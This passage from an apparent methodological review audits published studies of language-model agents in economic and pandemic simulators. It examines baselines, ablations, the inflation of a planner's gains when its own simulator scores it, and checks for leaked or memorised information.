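According to the summary, LAMP earned a return 63.5 percent higher than a learning algorithm without language and 34.0 percent higher than a language model alone. The table shows average household reward. MADDPG is the learning algorithm inside LAMP, and ReAct prompts a language model to alternate between reasoning and acting.

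| Method | Training economy | Slowdown | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 8.52 | 8.21 | 8.18 |
| Simple rule | 7.60 | 7.39 | 7.36 |
| ReAct | 7.44 | 6.95 | 7.05 |
| Random decisions | 6.53 | 6.17 | 6.24 |
| Language model alone | 6.35 | 5.94 | 6.03 |
| MADDPG alone | 5.21 | 5.07 | 5.19 |

The two baselines in the summary, MADDPG and the language model alone, score below random decisions. LAMP beats the simple rule by 12.1 percent, which is still a clear lead given eight seeds and standard deviations of 0.13 for LAMP and 0.33 for the rule.

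Most of the 63.5 percent gain reflects how badly MADDPG does in this simulator. With a different learning algorithm, MAPPO, the reward was 8.61 without language and 8.67 with it, a gain of 0.06 points compared with 3.31 for MADDPG. MAPPO without language also did slightly better than the main version of LAMP. These results suggest that LAMP's gains do depend on one algorithm, although Ma and colleagues present the MAPPO result as evidence that they don't.

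The evaluation of LAMP included two economies it hadn't trained on, a slowdown and a crisis. In the stable economy used for training, capital loses 6 percent of its value a year and the interest rate is 4 percent. These figures are 12 and 8 percent in the slowdown, and both are 10 percent in the crisis. The tax on consumption also changes. LAMP's lead over the simple rule stayed at about 11 percent in both new economies, which is good evidence that the complete system tolerates changed parameters. However, these economies weren't much harsher, since even random decisions earned only 4 to 6 percent less reward than in the stable economy. The MAPPO comparison covers only the stable economy, so it doesn't show whether language helps a strong algorithm when conditions change.

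Average reward also doesn't measure how long the economies last. Total welfare in these results is roughly average reward times the number of years, so dividing total welfare by average reward gives the length of a typical run. In the slowdown, LAMP's economies lasted about 256 years on average and ReAct's almost 300. LAMP's average reward was 18 percent higher than ReAct's, but its total welfare was only 1 percent higher.

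Ma and colleagues then removed one part of LAMP at a time:

| Part removed | Average reward | Years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.52 | 300 |
| Statements between households | 8.42 | 300 |
| Store of successful past reasoning | 8.45 | 150 |
| Reasoning about long-term trends | 5.31 | 219 |
| Reasoning about sudden shocks | 8.18 | 208 |
| Timing of the reasoning (random instead) | 8.52 | 141 |

The exchange of statements, which gives the system much of its social character, adds only about 1 percent to reward. Reasoning about long-term trends matters most, since reward without it is close to that of MADDPG alone. The other parts mainly affect how long the economy survives. Ma and colleagues report no spread for these figures.

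None of these tests shows whether the content of the text matters. A control could check this by giving each household text written for another household or another year. If the reward stayed the same, the extra inputs would be helping for some other reason, perhaps by making training more stable. That is plausible because MADDPG alone needed 200 rounds of training instead of 80 to keep the economy from collapsing after a single step.

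The prompts also give information that a household would have to infer. They name the textbook model behind the simulator, Bewley–Aiyagari. When a household has to guess how rich the others are from their statements, the prompt gives the number in each group: one rich, four in the middle and five poor. A rerun without these hints would show whether they affect the results.

LAMP still outperforms a simple rule in the audit, including under changed parameters. However, the audit does not support the claim that language greatly improves learned economic decisions, because the improvement almost disappears with a better algorithm.

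### Planning and scoring in the same model

An agent can also use a simulator to plan. In Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), *Economic World Model*, a language model proposes several tax or pension policies, simulates each one and chooses among them. The simulator, called an economic world model, is a version of EconGym fitted to US data. The researchers trained its households on consumer surveys from 2014 to 2018 and adjusted other parameters to match the economy from 2015 to 2019. For comparison, the same language model chose policies without simulating them, with the same goal of high GDP.

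| Policy | Gain in total reward, no epidemic | Gain in total reward, epidemic in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 6.13% | 6.55% |
| Pensions | 1.24% | 1.71% |

These are averages over five paired seeds. The larger figure in the summary, 10.29 percent, is the difference in GDP in the final year, 2025, for the scenario where the language model sets taxes and an epidemic occurs.

All these outcomes are simulated. Mi and colleagues describe no separate model for scoring, so the world model seems to both guide the choice and grade it. That inflates the result. Suppose each candidate policy has a true value q, and the model predicts q + e, where e is the model's error. Across candidates, q and e are independent and normally distributed with variances v and w. An agent that picks the best of three predictions gains, on average, compared with a random pick:

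gain in the planning model = 0.85·√(v + w)

true gain = 0.85·v / √(v + w)

The first formula is the usual one for the advantage of the best of three draws. The second follows because only a share v/(v + w) of the differences between predictions reflects real differences between policies.

| Standard deviation of true values | Standard deviation of model errors | Gain in the planning model | True gain |
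|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.7 | 0 |

As the model becomes less accurate, the measured gain from planning grows and the real gain shrinks. In the last row, planning appears to help even though all the policies are equally good. Running more seeds would not reveal this, because the model makes the same errors on every seed. If the planning runs shared the scoring run's seed or included the 2020 epidemic, the agent would also have seen future shocks.

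How much of the gain is real depends on how well the simulator predicts the response to the chosen policies. With planning, the language model chose lower and less progressive income taxes. People in the simulation then worked more, and by 2025 total hours were 13 percent higher without the epidemic and 15 percent higher with it. GDP rose mainly because of these longer hours.

The model is weak at predicting changes in working hours. In surveys from 2020 to 2024, its typical error for the change in a person's hours was 94 percent of the standard deviation of the actual changes, so it explained about 12 percent of their variation (1 − 0.94²). It also predicted zero hours for only 7 percent of people, when 24 percent reported not working. Its one-year forecasts of national output, consumption and capital for 2024 were much better, all within 0.8 percent of the actual values. But output changes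 little from one year to the next, so an accurate forecast of its level doesn't show that the model can predict how people would respond to a new tax.

Mi and colleagues already have a second model that could help with scoring. They implemented a life-cycle model by the economist Mark Gertler and gave it and the world model the same path of early government borrowing. Consumption rose and investment fell in both, but output rose by 0.1 percent in the world model and fell by 0.5 percent in Gertler's. The two models may therefore also differ on whether a tax plan raises GDP. Gertler's model might need changes before it could score income taxes, but even a rough check with it would be more informative than running more seeds in the world model.

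The experiment also can't separate the language model's judgement from the benefit of search. A program could draw the same number of policies at random, simulate them and keep the best. If it matched the language model, the gain would come from access to the simulator. Remembered history is less likely to explain the gain, because the language model had the same memory with and without planning.

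The results support only the claim that searching in this model finds policies that score better in the same model. This also holds for other goals. When the goal was welfare, planning led to higher taxes, and final-year welfare was 34 percent higher while GDP was 11 percent lower. When the goal was a large pension fund, the average contribution rate rose from 9.4 to 17.5 percent and the fund ended 87 percent larger.

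### Rescheduling travel during an epidemic

The agents in *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* control only when people travel between US states. The number of travellers from each state is fixed for each planning period, six weeks by default, and the receiving state's agent decides how to spread their arrivals over the weeks. For example, if 80,000 people would arrive over eight weeks, the agent could admit 5,000 in the first week instead of 10,000, and 15,000 in the fourth. An epidemic model then calculates infections and deaths from April to December 2020.

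In an experiment with five states, the agents reduced total infections by 25.7 percent and deaths by 34.0 percent compared with actual policy. The summary gives reductions of 39.0 and 27.0 percent across states, which may come from a second experiment with 20 states. The summary also reports reductions in infections of up to 63.7 percent in individual states.

The study passes the check against floor policies. Random rescheduling did worse than actual policy. An expert-written rule that adjusted travel as the epidemic changed did better than actual policy but worse than the agents. The agents therefore didn't succeed just because any change to the travel schedule would help.

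The size of the effect, a reduction of more than 60 percent, is harder to explain. Suppose a state has 1,000 cases, local cases grow by 10 percent a week, and 10 infected travellers arrive each week. After six weeks the state has about 1,849 cases. If all 60 travellers arrive in the last week instead, it has about 1,832, which is 0.9 percent fewer. After six such periods the reduction is about 2 percent, and with ten times as many infected travellers it is about 11 percent. The published model is more complex because agents in several states act at once, and fewer infected people then leave each state. Even so, a reduction that large requires travel to play a very large part in the simulated epidemic.

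In Mississippi, the actual incidence rate rose after the state reopened in June 2020 and passed 80 late in the year, but the simulated rate stayed below 40 under the agent's schedule. The agent controlled only arrivals from other states, not the reopening, so an evaluator should check what share of simulated infections comes from travellers and whether that share matches estimates for 2020.

The comparison also depends on where the figures for actual policy come from. If they come from the same epidemic model, run with actual travel, errors in the model affect both sides. If they are the recorded cases and deaths, any tendency of the model to predict too few infections makes the agents' policies look more successful.

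The training data of current language models also covers the epidemic. If the prompts name the states or give dates, an agent could recall which states had a summer surge and limit arrivals from them in advance. Renaming the states and moving the surge to different ones would show whether the agents respond to the data they are given.

Finally, a real state government may be unable to carry out the policy. It would need the power to set a weekly quota of travellers from every other state, and people would have to postpone their journeys rather than cancel them.

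The comparison with the expert rule supports the claim that the agents schedule travel well in this simulator. The claim that they would have prevented a quarter of infections in 2020 also depends on whether the simulator models travel accurately and whether states could have enforced the policy.

### The checks side by side

In the table below, "partly" means that the researchers ran a weaker version of the check or covered only some of the results, and a dash means no verdict. "Not reported" leaves open whether the score is an artifact.

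| Check | Karten and colleagues (taxes) | Mi and colleagues (EconGym) | Ma and colleagues (LAMP) | Mi and colleagues (world model) | *Coordinated Pandemic Control* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor policies | partly | done | done | partly | done |
| Several seeds, matched across policies | not reported | – | partly | done | – |
| Tests for leaked information | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | – |
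| Tests for memory | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | – |
| Search for loopholes | not reported | – | not reported | not reported | – |
| Altered or removed observations | not reported | not reported | partly | not reported | – |
| Changed parameters or equations | partly | not reported | partly | not reported | partly |

The marks show whether someone ran a check, not how the agent did on it. For example, the tax planner might do just as well with workers that run on a different language model, and the world model's tax plan might also raise GDP in Gertler's model.
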